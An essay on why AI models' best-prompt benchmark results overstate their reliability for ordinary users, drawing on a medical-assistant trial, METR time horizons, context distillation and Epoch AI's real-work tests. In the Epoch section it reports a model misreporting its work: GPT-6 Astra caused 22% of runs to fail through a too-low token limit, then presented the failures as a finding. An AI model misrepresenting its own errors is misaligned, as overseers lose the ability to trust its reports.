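A simulated user can't show what real people will do with a model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised study with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing someone with symptoms. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance.

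The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use any source they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

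The control group named a relevant condition about 47% of the time. People with a model did worse at this, and they were no better than the control group at choosing what to do.

The transcripts show problems on both sides of the conversation. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the first message left out important information. The models mentioned at least one relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, well below the 95% they achieved with the full scenario. Participants then often omitted that condition from their final answers, perhaps because the models also suggested wrong ones and the participants couldn't tell which to believe. Success fell by perhaps 25 points because of what people told the models, and by at least 30 more between the models' suggestions and the participants' answers.

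Small differences in wording also mattered. Two participants sent similar descriptions of a bleed on the brain. A model told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to get emergency care.

These models were from 2024, and the participants were imagining symptoms rather than suffering from them. Newer models may ask better questions, so the percentages are a poor guide to a current chatbot. The study is still strong evidence that you can't infer users' results from a model's score alone, because the same models produced both rows of the table. The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated patients, which did better than the real participants and didn't predict the real participants' failures well. This supports Laban and Hayashi's view that real conversations go worse than their simulated ones.

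*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 39 medical benchmarks, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. Leading models scored 84–90% on tests of medical knowledge, but 45–69% on tests that resembled clinical practice. The review is weaker evidence about reliability than the randomised study. The two groups of tests contain different questions, so the practical tests may just be harder, and a model can do badly on them because it lacks knowledge. Most of the practical tests also don't involve patients typing their own questions.

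### Replacing the skilled user

The argument for inferring dependable behaviour from success under the best prompt is that these failures may be temporary. Model developers can see them too, and there are three ways to reduce the need for a skilled user.

The simplest option is to wait for better models. Later models sorted five numbers easily under any prompt, and the newest models in Rabanser and colleagues' study were modestly less sensitive to rewording. OpenAI's single-prompt results in mathematics also suggest that users now need much less skill to get a model to do difficult work.

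Software can also do some of the user's work by rewriting a vague request, collecting details scattered through a conversation, or making several attempts and checking them. If a program can recognise every correct answer, Model B needs only three attempts to succeed 99.9% of the time. Checking works very well for proofs in Lean but less well for an explanation of a tax letter, because the checker may make the same mistake about the tax rule as the model.

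Finally, developers can train a model to behave by default as it does under a good prompt. The best-known example is step-by-step reasoning. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems, which raised a GPT-3 model's success rate on one set of problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. Users in 2022 had to know the phrase, but developers have since trained many models to think before they answer, so users get most of the benefit without asking for it.

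A more general method is *context distillation*, which Askell, Bai and colleagues described in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They started with a prompt of about 4,600 words that contained 14 conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They then fine-tuned the model to behave without the prompt as it had behaved with it, by minimising

**KL( P_original(text | prompt) ‖ P_new(text) )**

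The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the new model gives every text the same probability without the prompt as the original model did with the prompt.

This training raises s(q) for ordinary prompts towards its value for the best prompt, without changing w(q). If it worked perfectly for GPT-3's sorting, everyone would get a correct list 76% of the time. To do better, developers need some other signal, such as a reward for correct answers. The training may also fail to carry over to requests unlike those it covered. Mistral 7B's improvement at respecting users' preferences did extend to new topics and longer conversations, which is encouraging.

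Reinforcement learning can also make a model more consistent, but sometimes it makes the model fail consistently. For example, ProRL's original model occasionally solved each of two problems, while the trained model usually solved one and never the other. On these problems, training made a model that resembled Model B more like Model A. This helps someone with the first problem, but someone with the second can no longer get a solution by trying again.

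So the third claim is often a reasonable prediction about later models, even when it is false of the current one. If a good prompt brings out an ability, developers have several ways to make that ability available to everyone, as they largely did with step-by-step reasoning. How quickly they do this depends on whether they notice the failure and can recognise a good answer.

### Half the time on long tasks

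The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than those in most of these studies. METR measures this with *time horizons*. It estimates how long each task in a large set would take a human expert, then fits a curve to each model's results:

**P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)**

Here t is the time a human takes on the task, b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

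A model that can do more than three days of skilled work half the time is very impressive, but few people would give it such work without checking the result. The tasks it can complete more reliably are much shorter. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks one-fifth as long as its 50% horizon. If its 50% horizon is 27 hours, those tasks take about five and a half hours. If the same curve holds at higher success rates, the model will succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about eight minutes.

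Eight minutes is only a rough estimate. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because an accurate one would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to a few broken ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so the true 99% horizon could be well above or below eight minutes. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% horizon, since the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. If that is right, models will become dependable at tasks of a given length, but later than they reach 50% success on them.

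METR's figures are also closer to a best-prompt result than to ordinary use. Before a full test, its staff choose the software around the model and fix avoidable failures on a small set of practice tasks. The tasks are self-contained and mostly have success criteria that a program can check. When the staff instead judged the work as a whole, scores dropped substantially.

Some tasks in the November results called for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its employees found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

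Figures from inside AI companies support this. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one at 80% success, and 41 times as long as Google's.

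Part of this difference comes from how people measure time. METR's experts are new to each task, while OpenAI's staff know their own code, so work that takes an employee three hours might take METR's experts much longer. Naam also compares extrapolations with measurements. But these differences probably don't fully explain a gap of more than 30 times. The gap suggests that success on clean, checkable tasks greatly overstates how often a model will succeed on the requests people make at work.

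### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece, so the score doesn't mean that 65% of the work was usable (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

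The arithmetic is the same as for pass^k, with criteria in place of attempts. If a task has ten criteria and a model meets each one independently 65% of the time, it meets all ten only about 1% of the time. In practice the criteria are related, so the true figure is probably higher, but a model can still meet most criteria on average while fully completing almost no tasks.

Such work still needs an expert to check it. In one experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who didn't examine the set-up would have had no reason to doubt that finding.

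Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard on any task in November either. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's work and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for any plan to have them check their own work.

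Epoch's test understates progress in one respect. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and now partly automates that step. If a test drops the tasks that models can do, only tasks they fail will remain.

AI agents have improved rapidly at paid freelance projects. The Remote Labor Index measures how often people judge an AI's work to be at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Most of the work would still disappoint a client, but the top score has risen more than sixteenfold in about a year, so a conclusion about what models can't dependably do may soon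 be out of date.

### Who will be writing the prompts

Results under the best prompt are the right evidence of what a determined user could obtain. Suppose a developer is testing whether a model could help a criminal break into a bank's computers. The criminal can try hundreds of prompts, learn from other people's successes and test whether the resulting program works. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. The model would look safe on an average over ordinary prompts, so the developer should use the best prompts available and treat a single success as a warning.

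Success under the best prompt is appropriate evidence for a mathematician with a proof checker, who can discard every failure and needs only one success. It also helps a researcher who wants to know whether a model needs more knowledge or just a better prompt.

Success under the best prompt is poor evidence of what ordinary users will get, especially when they can't recognise a bad answer. Finding that out requires collecting prompts from the people who will use the model, running each prompt several times and observing what those people do with the answers. Bean and colleagues did most of this, and their results were very different from those of testing the models alone.

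Many products fall between these cases, because a company writes part of the prompt and its customers write the rest. A company that offers to explain tax letters could find an excellent prompt once and use it for everyone. Its customers would no longer need to know that the explanation should be short and free of jargon, but they would still have to mention that their mother is deaf, unless the company made sure the model asked.
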